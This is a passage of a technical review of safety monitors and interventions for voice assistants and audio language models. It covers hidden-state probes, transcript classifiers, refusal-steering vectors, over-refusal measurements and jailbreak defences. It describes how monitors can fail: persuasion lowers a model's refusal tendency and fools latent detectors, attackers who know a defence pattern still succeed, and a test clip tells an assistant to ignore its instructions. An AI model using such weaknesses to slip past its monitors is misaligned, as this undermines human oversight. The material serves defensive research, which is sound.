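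Kang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it identified both the risk in the sound and the risk in the words. AudioGuard averaged 87.1% over seven test sets, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3, which they prompted to act as a judge. The exact figures are doubtful, because on one test set the paper gives 89.0% for sound and words together but 79.0% for sound alone, and a joint score can't be higher than the score for one of its parts. Accuracy also combines missed harms with false alarms, and a developer needs to know the rate of each.

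A monitor can also pass the whole recording to a second audio language model. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, SALMONN-Guard, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni trained further on about 10,000 recordings. It judges the recording together with any typed request. It raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. The share of harmful recordings it missed is less clear, because the paper gives 11.3% in its results table and about 20% in its abstract, while the table's breakdown works out to 9.0%.

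These separate systems are slow for conversation. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that transcribing speech with a small Whisper model and then classifying the text takes about 250 to 320 milliseconds. Qwen3-Omni needs about that long, in theory, to start speaking. AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds. The assistant can start preparing its reply during the check, as long as it doesn't speak or act until the check finishes.

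### The speech encoder

A monitor that reads the encoder doesn't have to wait for a transcript. VoiceSHIELD-Small, which Ranjan and colleagues developed at the company Emvo, averages the output of a small Whisper encoder over a 30-second window and passes the average to a small neural network. This takes 45 to 60 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 180 to 220 for the full system with a transcript. The encoder accounts for most of the shorter time, so an assistant that already runs a similar encoder would need to add only the small network.

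In the company's own test, VoiceSHIELD flagged 1 of 647 safe clips and missed 7 of 300 malicious ones, though another table in the paper implies six misses at the same setting. These are excellent results, but almost a third of the test clips were malicious. If a real service received 100,000 requests a day and 100 were malicious, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 98 of those and flag about 154 safe requests, so roughly three in five alarms would be false. Because the test produced only one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, which would mean about 860 false alarms a day.

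The safe and malicious clips were also easy to tell apart. Voice actors recorded them in English in a studio. Safe requests included setting a timer, while malicious ones included telling the assistant to ignore its instructions, so a detector could do well by recognising a few typical words. Ranjan and colleagues kept the proportion of malicious clips equal across the training and test sets, but they don't describe separating the sets by speaker or wording.

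The errors show where the detector might struggle outside a studio. Four of the seven missed clips had loud background noise, and two were under two seconds long. Averaging over 30 seconds may have diluted the short ones. In the one safe clip that the detector flagged, the speaker had a non-native accent and a second person was talking over them.

Better recordings wouldn't solve every problem. In one of the malicious requests, a speaker claims to be the system administrator and asks for a password reset. Whether that is an attack depends on who is calling, which can't be determined from the words alone.

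### The language model's audio positions

A detector here can use states that the assistant computes anyway. *AERIC* (2026), a study of text models, calls a monitor "same-pass" if it uses only such states, without running the model again or using a separate guard model. If the assistant processes sound as it arrives, a same-pass detector on audio positions can also raise an alarm before the user finishes speaking.

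The best-documented example for speech is OMNIGUARD, from Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*. Its premise is that a detector should read the layer where a recording and its transcript look most alike, because what it learns about harmful requests should then carry over between speech and text. To find this layer, they ran 636 recordings and their transcripts through LLaMA-Omni, an audio language model with 32 layers. They averaged the hidden states over each input and computed, for each layer,

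$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(a_i, t_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(a_i, t_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the average state for recording $i$ and $t_i$ the average state for its transcript. The second term matters because all the states in a layer may point in similar directions. A layer where matching pairs score 0.80 and mismatched pairs 0.75 has a $U$ of only 0.05. A layer with 0.60 and 0.30 is a better choice, because its $U$ is 0.30.

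Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network on layer 21, where the score peaked, using harmful and harmless English requests they had converted to synthetic speech. It averaged 93.1% accuracy over nine audio test sets. But some of these sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on them. Its lowest accuracy, 82.0%, was on a set of online comments that includes harmless ones. The results show that the detector catches many harmful requests, but not how often it would interrupt an ordinary user.

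They also didn't test whether layer 21 was the best choice for audio. They compared layers only in a text model, where the selected layer averaged 73.4% and three others averaged 59.1 to 68.3%. The method also suits some targets better than others. A layer where speech closely matches its transcript is a sensible place to detect what people say, but it may be a poor place to detect fear, which the transcript doesn't contain. In some models, a speaker's tone and age are easier to detect several layers earlier.

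Studies of text models suggest that a monitor should read more than one layer. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for harmful content on each layer of Qwen3-4B. The best single layers were in the middle of the network, with an F1 score of about 79%. Their detector, SIREN, picks out the most useful numbers in every layer and gives more weight to the layers that did well alone. It scored about 8 points higher than the best single layer, though some of that gain may come from replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

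In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage with a purely linear probe. The probe, developed at Anthropic, monitors for dangerous exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model writes its reply. It worked best when it read every layer, and it let more attacks through when it read fewer.

None of the speech detectors described here combines layers in this way, so recommending it for a voice assistant extends a result from text. It could plausibly work, since letters, words and tone are clearest at different depths. But it could also fail, because extra layers give a detector more ways to overfit to the voices or recording conditions in its training data.

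Another option is to use the logit lens to read the audio positions as words. Fan and colleagues point out that this needs only one matrix multiplication per position. In Qwen3-Omni, however, that matrix has about 311 million entries, while a linear detector for a single property needs about 2,000 weights, so running a dedicated detector at every position takes far less computation. The lens is more useful for investigating an alarm, since it can show which words the model's internal states resemble. Fan and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it can reveal decisions that matter for safety, such as a refusal or a call to an outside service.

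### The state just before answering

By the last input position, the model has processed the recording, the written instructions and the earlier conversation. Reading the model's state at that one position takes very little time. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained a small neural network on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, at this position. The network ran in under a millisecond, compared with cited delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for separate guard models. Its F1 score ranged from 83% to 99% on three text datasets.

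However, the detector may be reading the model's plan to refuse instead of the harm in the request. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a detector's score as a mixture:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the model's judgement of how harmful request $x$ is, $P$ is its tendency to refuse, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $b$ is large, the detector can perform well on ordinary requests and still fail when a user persuades the model to comply, because persuasion lowers $P$ and therefore the score.

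Researchers tested 15 text models on reworded harmful and harmless requests. To compare detectors fairly with the models' own refusals, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. Detectors that read the state just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models themselves refused 32%. Part of the gain came from replies that hedged or declined in unusual words, which the automatic check had counted as answers.

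They then looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. If a detector measured only the harm in a request, its scores couldn't predict which model had refused. Scores from just before the reply did follow each model's decision. Scores from the end of the user's request mostly didn't, but they were also worse at finding harm. At that position, the published detector they set out to test did worse in every model than a classifier that only counts words and word pairs.

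The commercial assistants that Bartelds and colleagues tested nearly always approved the frightened customer's bank transfer, so a voice monitor that depends on the model's tendency to refuse would have had little to detect.

Training probes on harmful requests that the model answered can reduce this dependence. *AEGIS* (2026) did this for an audio language model. It trained a separate probe on each layer's state at the last input position to distinguish harmful requests the model had answered unsafely from harmless ones it had answered safely. The two kinds became easier to separate in the middle and deep layers. The model's tendency to refuse stayed close to zero, so the probes must have used something other than a planned refusal.

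A probe may detect the sound of the recordings instead of the harm in them. On Qwen2-Audio, *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) found that a deep-layer probe did no better than a simple classifier run on the input sound, and that the probe detected the alteration to the recording rather than unsafe behaviour.

### The reply and the action

A monitor can check what the assistant says and does only at the output. Checks on actions can be exact. An instruction to transfer money includes an amount and an account, so an ordinary program can apply fixed rules to it, such as a limit on transfers to newly added accounts. These rules work whether the customer whispered, spoke Javanese or persuaded the model with a long story. But they don't detect fear, so a customer acting under threat could still make a transfer within the limit.

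Checking speech is harder because a text filter needs enough words to classify, and waiting for them delays the reply. Transcribing the finished audio also catches cases where the synthesised words differ from the text. In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025), transcribing generated speech and moderating the transcript caught at least 66% of harmful output. Neither check detects a threatening or seductive tone when the words are harmless.

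### What deployed products use

There is little public evidence about how companies monitor their current voice products. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes what the company did in 2024, but that model is now well out of date. OpenAI ran a text moderation model on transcripts of what users said, to block requests for violent or erotic speech. A separate classifier checked the generated audio and stopped the assistant if its voice didn't match an approved one.

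Later accounts from outside the large developers suggest that monitoring still relies mainly on text. Ranjan and colleagues describe transcription followed by text moderation as the standard design in production. The SALMONN-Guard paper states that most providers rely on text-only safeguards. Neither paper documents a particular product, and Ranjan and colleagues are presenting their own alternative. Qwen3-Omni's design allows for a text filter, but that isn't evidence that a service uses one.

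The clearest evidence from real traffic concerns text. For a month from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in shadow mode, without affecting users, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scored every exchange and sent the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier, which judged them together with the probe. The combined system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Some of those exchanges may have deserved a refusal, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate. The system added 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous safeguard.

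A voice assistant could use the same arrangement, with a detector on hidden states that needs little compute and a slower check that runs only when necessary. If the slower check took 1.4 seconds, as AudioGuard does, and 5.5% of requests needed it, it would add less than 80 milliseconds of delay on average, though about one caller in 18 would notice a pause. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of the probe and the larger classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a detector on hidden states with one on the transcript.

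### Averages, maxima and false alarms

A detector on audio positions produces many scores for each recording, and the monitor has to turn them into one decision. In the recording about the Kennedy assassination, Fan and colleagues could read the relevant concept at only 5 of 34 audio positions. Suppose a detector gives those five positions a score of 0.9 and the other 29 a score of 0.05. The average is

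$$\frac{5 \times 0.9 + 29 \times 0.05}{34} = 0.175$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a monitor would miss the concept if it used the average but easily find it if it used the maximum.

The maximum has its own cost. If each position has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the recording is

$$1 - 0.99^{34} \approx 0.29$$

A detector that looks accurate at single positions would interrupt more than a quarter of harmless recordings. Qwen3-Omni uses 12.5 positions a second, so a 30-second request has 375 positions, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about 98%. Neighbouring positions share much of the same sound, so real errors tend to cluster and the true rates should be lower than these estimates. Developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on whole recordings because the single-position rate doesn't determine it.

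Requiring several positions to agree is a useful compromise. Assuming the same error rate and independent errors, the chance that at least three of 34 positions give a false alarm is about 0.5%, and the monitor would still catch the concept that appears at five positions. But Sternberg and colleagues found that many spoken words are readable at only one or two positions, so a three-position rule would miss them.

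Anthropic's text probe smooths its scores over time, and speech also needs different settings for this smoothing. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd score couldn't get an exchange flagged. In Qwen3-Omni, 16 audio positions cover about 1.3 seconds. If a dangerous word raised the score to 0.9 at one position and the other 15 scored 0.05, the average would be only 0.10.

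Averaging across positions works better for lasting properties, such as fear or a whisper, which usually affect most of an utterance. The average reduces random errors at individual positions. A monitor that has to catch both the word "savings" and a frightened voice should probably combine positions differently for each. OMNIGUARD, SIREN and VoiceSHIELD all average, so their results don't show how well the same layers would work for brief signals.

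### How to choose layers on a new model

The layer maps differ too much between models for a developer to copy a layer number from a published study. The following procedure requires access to the assistant's hidden states, which outside auditors of commercial products usually don't have.

1. Define one event for each detector, such as "the caller asks to move money while under pressure". Decide whether the evidence lies in the words, the voice, the earlier conversation or a combination. If it depends on the conversation, the encoder can't be the only reading point.

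2. Record matched examples. For every harmful request, include a harmless one with nearly the same words, and the same request in a different tone. Include some pairs that contain the same words in a different order, like the earlier commands about the door and the window. Use real voices for at least the final tests.

3. Separate the training, selection and test recordings by speaker and by wording.

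4. Store the hidden states of every encoder and language model layer, at every audio position and at the last position before the reply. Don't average them yet.

5. Train the same simple detector on each layer, and compare the average, the maximum and a rule that requires several positions. Use the selection recordings to choose among them. A layer in the middle of a group that all do well is a safer choice than a single high peak. Then test whether adding two or three layers from other depths helps. For detectors of spoken content, the agreement score from OMNIGUARD can shorten the list of layers without any harmful examples.

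6. Compare the result with simpler monitors: word counts from a transcript, a good text classifier, a classifier on the raw sound and the assistant's own refusals. Set every threshold to give the same number of false alarms, as Mishra and colleagues did, and compare how many harmful requests each one catches. If the detector on hidden states can't beat the transcript, use the transcript.

7. Report misses separately for harmful requests that the assistant refused and those it answered. A detector that catches only the first group adds little protection.

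8. Test on voices, accents, languages and noise that the detector has never encountered, and give the misses and false alarms for each group. An overall average could hide a detector that repeatedly blocks people with one accent.

The last step needs more recordings than most of these studies used. To be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test roughly 3,000 harmless recordings with no false alarms. The developer needs that many for each accent or language the claim covers. Smaller samples can still reveal large problems, such as a detector that flags 5% of speakers from one region.

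The strictest test for accents trains the detector on all accents but one, measures it on the one left out, and repeats this for each accent. Synthetic voices help fill gaps in the data but may all share the artefacts of one synthesiser. Children's and older people's voices need their own tests, as do phone lines and cheap microphones.

Monitors need a similar test across languages, where reading a transcript may have an advantage. Kang and colleagues trained AudioGuard's text classifier only on English, and it still improved on the model they started from in all 17 languages they tested. Verma and colleagues tested OMNIGUARD on text in 73 languages and ciphers, but they trained its audio detector only on English speech, so the text results may not carry over to spoken Telugu or Ukrainian.

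Billa's tests add the chatter of several speakers at four levels, from fairly quiet to as loud as the main speaker, and the same levels can be used to test a monitor in noise. Comparing the layers again at each level is more useful than testing only the layer that did best on clean speech, because a slightly weaker layer may hold up better in a noisy kitchen.

A detector that passes should then run in shadow mode on real traffic, where people can review its alarms before it blocks anyone. The developer also needs to repeat the comparison whenever the assistant changes, because the old detector will keep producing scores even if they are no longer reliable.

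## Where should an intervention act?

When a monitor flags a call, the most dependable place to act is outside the network, by holding the reply or the bank transfer until a second check has finished. Developers can also intervene inside the network by steering its hidden states or retraining some layers. Steering has sharply reduced harmful answers to spoken requests in one widely studied model, but has had less effect in newer ones. The experiments don't show which layer produces the effect, and nearly every method makes the assistant refuse some harmless requests.

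### Reading layers and intervention layers

An intervention has to change a property before the model has finished using it, so a layer where the property is easy to read may be a poor place to change it. Suppose a monitor detects a caller's fear at the audio positions in layer 5 of a 48-layer model. Altering the state at only one of those positions may change nothing, because the model can get the same information from neighbouring positions. Altering all of them at layer 45 may be too late, because the positions where the model writes its reply have already used the audio. In Qwen3-Omni, Fan and colleagues found that patching the last fifth of the layers had no effect, although their lens was most accurate there.

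Training experiments show the same mismatch in one model but not in another. Yang and colleagues taught two assistants to take a speaker's age into account, and could read age best from layers 0 to 6. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training only layers 7 to 14 worked just as well as training only layers 0 to 6 (average scores of 0.930 and 0.925, where 1 is perfect). In Kimi-Audio, training layers 0 to 6 was clearly better (0.920 against 0.700).

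### The steering vector

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, give the usual recipe for steering a text model towards refusal. It starts with a set $R$ of requests the model refused and a set $C$ of requests it answered, and takes the difference between their average hidden states at layer $\ell$:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{(\ell)}(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h^{(\ell)}(x), \qquad h'^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, r^{(\ell)}$$

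The states come from the last input position, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, but the vector keeps every difference between them, so if the refused requests are also longer, it will partly encode length.

In its basic form, the method adds the same vector whatever the user asks. This pushes harmless requests towards refusal as well, which causes over-refusal.

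### SARSteer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on speech in *SARSteer*. They converted harmful written requests to speech with a synthesiser from OpenAI and had a language model rewrite each one as a similar but harmless request. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" They used 100 pairs to compute vectors and 250 for testing. With every recording, they included a typed instruction to give detailed steps.

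Two vectors were first computed from the spoken requests. One was the average state for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. The other compared harmful requests that the model refused with those it answered. Both vectors made Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio answer more harmful requests.

SARSteer gets its vector from written words instead. The researchers ran each harmful recording twice, once with the usual instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to it, and took the difference between the average states. To protect harmless requests, they then found the ten directions in which the states for harmless requests vary most and removed those from the vector:

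$$\hat{v} = \mu_{\text{harmful + refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})\,\hat{v}$$

The columns of $U$ are the ten directions. SARSteer adds $0.1\,v_{\perp}$ to the hidden states at every layer while the model writes its reply. Because it changes all layers together, its success can't show which layer is best to change.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The balanced refusal rate is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused, so a model that refuses everything scores 50%.

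| Model | No defence | Harmless-minus-harmful vector | Refused-minus-answered vector | SARSteer | Balanced refusal rate, before and after SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% | 70.2% → 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% | 71.8% → 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% → 94.0% |
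| Voxtral Mini | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% | 71.4% → 69.2% |

The gain is large for Qwen2-Audio and small for Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral. In the three newer models, SARSteer refused no more than 1.6% of the harmless requests. SARSteer did badly on a sixth model, MiDashengLM. It eliminated harmful answers, but the balanced rate fell from 57.2% to 53.2%, which means the model refused harmful requests only about six percentage points more often than harmless ones.

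Defences that add a written warning to the prompt caused more over-refusal. One of them cut Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers to 12.0%, close to SARSteer's result, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.6% to 63.6%. Yet the model's average score on a general test of audio ability fell only from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10. With SARSteer, Qwen2-Audio scored 7.53 on that test, and Kimi-Audio scored 7.10, down from 7.20. These scores show the models still work on ordinary tasks, but they can't rule out over-refusal.

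The refusal figures are rough because Lin and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "avoid" and "it's important to note". A separate language model judged whether replies were harmful. By these measures, Qwen2-Audio without any defence refused 62.0% of harmful requests and answered 51.6%, so at least 13.6% of its replies counted as both refusals and answers.

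### Does speech really resist steering?

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure of the audio vectors to how Qwen2-Audio represents speech. In two-dimensional plots of the model's hidden states, typed harmful and harmless requests overlap in early layers and separate later, while spoken harmful and harmless requests are separate from the earliest layers onward. They conclude that speech has no shared region through which a vector could move a request from one group to the other.

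A simpler explanation is that the first vector may have worked, but in the opposite direction. The usual method subtracts the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones, and safety-trained models mostly refuse harmful requests. The first audio vector runs the other way, from harmful to harmless. Adding it should make later layers treat a harmful request as harmless, and all five models in the table did answer more harmful requests. Random noise would be unlikely to have such a consistent effect. In Qwen3-Omni, the balanced rates imply that refusals of harmful requests fell from about 92% to 31%, while refusals of harmless ones fell from 1% to zero.

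The second vector has the right sign and still increased harmful answers in four of the five models, which is better evidence of a real difficulty. But the requests a model refuses differ in topic from those it answers, so the vector also reflects topic. Qwen3-Omni answered about 7% of harmful requests, so its average for answered requests probably rests on very few examples. Lin and colleagues also used the same $\alpha$ for every vector, although a longer vector changes the states more at the same $\alpha$.

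Other results suggest that vectors from audio can affect refusals. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) computed a difference in means from recordings and subtracted it in three models, including Qwen2-Audio. This somewhat reduced refusals of harmless recordings, but it also reduced refusals of harmful ones. On the version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training, both of the SARSteer paper's audio vectors lowered the rate of harmful answers from 62.8% to about 46%. But the balanced rate stayed near 50%, so the vectors may have made the model's replies worse without making it refuse more.

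Separation between harmful and harmless requests is also an odd reason for steering to fail, because a difference in means is only useful if the two groups differ. In *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that safety-trained audio models keep the groups apart, while the older Qwen-Audio, which refused nothing, mixed them together. In text models, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* links safety failures in less common languages to too little separation.

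The early separation may have little to do with harm. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, the intent of a spoken command becomes easy to read only from layer 7. In Qwen2-Audio, the encoder's output makes letters readable from layer 0, so the early layers could distinguish "fake" from "official". But the typed pairs differ by the same words, yet they overlap in early layers, so vocabulary alone can't explain why speech separates early and text doesn't.

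Length might explain why harmful and harmless requests differ in the first layers. "Obtain an official" has three more syllables than "make a fake", which add several audio positions in Qwen2-Audio but only about one token in text. Lin and colleagues read the state at the last input position, after the typed instruction. The final token is the same for every request, so any difference in the first layers must come from what attention has brought in from earlier positions. The number of audio positions could easily affect that. All the recordings also come from one synthesiser. With so little natural variation, a small difference between the harmful and harmless recordings, such as loudness or silence at the end, could stand out.

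The plots can't settle this because they use t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together when it flattens thousands of dimensions into two. It doesn't preserve the distances between groups, and groups that overlap in the plot may be easy to separate in the full space. The paper also reports a CKA score of 0.06 between harmful and harmless speech, compared with 0.67 for text. But CKA doesn't measure the distance between groups either, because it subtracts each group's average before comparing them. Two groups that differed only in position would still score 1. The low score means that the harmful requests vary among themselves in different ways than their harmless counterparts do, which could make a single steering vector unreliable.

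An experiment could settle this by testing the separation and the steering independently. To test the separation, researchers would record the pairs with real speakers, match their length and loudness, and include pairs in which both requests are harmless and one is a rewrite of the other. If the harmless pairs separate as early and as clearly, the early separation isn't about harm. To test the steering, they would compute vectors from spoken and typed versions of the same requests, scale them to equal length, and add them in both directions at one layer at a time, with random vectors as a control. If the harmful-minus-harmless vector from speech raises refusals, speech can be steered after all. If it fails at every layer and strength while the typed vector succeeds, the explanation by Lin and colleagues becomes much more convincing.

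### Retraining some of the layers

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, into changes inside the model and filters on its input. It names over-refusal as the main danger of changes inside the model.

Training selected layers to take the speaker into account makes a model only slightly less helpful to ordinary users on average. When Yang and colleagues trained layers 0 to 14 this way, a general helpfulness score fell from 73.4 to 72.3 in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 76.9 to 76.1 in Kimi-Audio. Training every layer lowered the scores slightly more. The harm is greater for people whose voices the model misjudges. If an adult with a high voice asks how to repair a lamp, the model might mistake them for a child and tell them to find a grown-up.

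To make models refuse harmful requests, *Reshaping Representation Space* freezes the audio encoder and trains small additions to the language model on 700 harmful questions and 700 harmless rewrites. The training moves the final state for harmful questions towards refusal and the state for harmless ones away from it. Over-refusal rose by only 0.88% on average across three generations of Qwen models. Lin and colleagues tried the method with 100 examples and found almost no benefit, so it seems to need the larger training set.

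Retraining can also weaken existing safeguards. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* notes that training on harmless data has weakened safety in text and image models, and that a harmless recording can resemble harmful ones in sound as well as content. A developer who trains a model to respond to a speaker's age therefore has to repeat the tests on harmful requests.

### Changing the incoming sound

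In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) add a fixed pattern to the mel-spectrogram of every recording, without changing the model. They optimised the pattern to make the model answer jailbreaks with a standard refusal. To protect ordinary speech, they confined it to frequency bands, usually 48 of 128, that strongly affect refusal but matter little for transcription.

Across four models and six kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 41.6% to 14.6%. The 4.6% in the paper's abstract is for one kind of attack. The pattern works well against attacks hidden in the sound, such as a burst of optimised noise. It does little against persuasion in plain words, where success fell from 41.2% to 36.0%. An attacker who knew the pattern still succeeded about two thirds of the time on LLaMA-Omni.

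This defence keeps the pattern on all the time, so any loss of quality affects every user. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 6.9% to 8.7%, or about two more wrong words in every hundred, and its chat score fell from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. Qwen2.5-Omni needed the pattern in all 128 bands, and its score fell from 7.26 to 6.02. Lyra-Base improved slightly. The tests used audiobooks and general audio questions, so they don't measure how often the pattern makes a model refuse a harmless request that sounds suspicious.

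### Handing the request to a second check

An assistant can pause a flagged request and send it to a text classifier or a person. This affects only the callers the monitor flags. They have to wait, and some will be judged without context that would have helped them, because a transcript leaves it out.

*AOR-Bench* shows how much that context can matter. It combines alarming speech with background sounds that make it harmless, such as a game or an emergency response. Human judges rated 92.0% of the sampled speech clips as harmful alone and 95.3% of the full recordings as harmless. Twelve audio models wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the full recordings. A text classifier given only the words would probably do no better, especially since Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that such classifiers often depend on particular keywords.

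Adding a written description of the background sounds lowered wrong refusals in every audio model tested. Asking GPT-Audio to reason about the background before deciding cut its wrong refusals from 43.0% to 18.0%. A second check should therefore receive a description of the sounds along with the transcript. It shouldn't treat that description as proof that a request is harmless, because an attacker can also play a cooking programme in the background.

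A person can weigh such things better, but review is expensive and requires someone to listen to private calls. If a service handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% to reviewers who need two minutes each, it needs about 33 hours of review a day. That may be reasonable for bank transfers but far too much for questions about the weather. For the frightened bank customer, review is better than steering because a spoken refusal could alert the person threatening her, whereas the bank can quietly delay the transfer while a trained employee takes over.

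### When a direction from text should work on speech

Developers have far more typed examples of harmful requests than spoken ones, so they would like to compute a direction from text and use it on speech. SARSteer calls its vector "text-derived" but doesn't test this, because both runs it compares include the spoken request. A direction computed from typed requests alone should work on speech if the conditions below hold.

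| Condition | Check before deployment |
|---|---|
| The model already refuses the requests in writing | Type the test requests and count the refusals |
| At the chosen layer, speech and text differ between harmful and harmless requests in the same way | Train a probe on typed requests and test it on spoken ones without retraining |
| Later layers respond to the direction equally in both cases | Add it at several strengths to typed and spoken versions of a request, and compare how much the probability of a refusal rises |
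| The effect survives real conditions | Repeat the test with real voices, accents, noise and new wording |

Steering can strengthen a distinction the model already makes between harmful and harmless requests, but it probably can't create one. In the version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training, SARSteer reduced harmful answers from 62.8% to 15.2%, but the balanced refusal rate reached only 58.2%.

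General similarity between speech and text states cannot replace the second and third checks. Hsu and colleagues found that these states resemble each other much more in Qwen2.5-Omni than in Qwen2-Audio, yet SARSteer helped Qwen2-Audio more. SARSteer acts while the model writes its reply, when the hidden states at the new positions always belong to text. Steering there may avoid much of the difference between speech and writing, so those positions are a better first choice than the audio positions.

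The wording used to compute a refusal vector also needs testing. When a long safety instruction replaced "I cannot assist with that.", SARSteer cut Kimi-Audio's harmful answers to 1.2%, but the model refused many more harmless requests, and the balanced refusal rate was 69.2% instead of 88.8%. A developer who measured only harmful answers would have chosen the long instruction.

Applying the vector only when a monitor raises an alarm reduces the number of harmless requests it affects. If the monitor flags 1% of harmless requests and steering makes the model refuse a third of those, the model refuses about one harmless request in 300. Sheng and colleagues propose instead a learned matrix that produces almost no change for harmless requests and the full refusal vector for harmful ones. The matrix preserved general ability well in text models, but it depends on the harmless requests used to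 build it. For a voice assistant, those would have to include requests from frightened callers, children, people in noisy kitchens and people who say alarming things for ordinary reasons.
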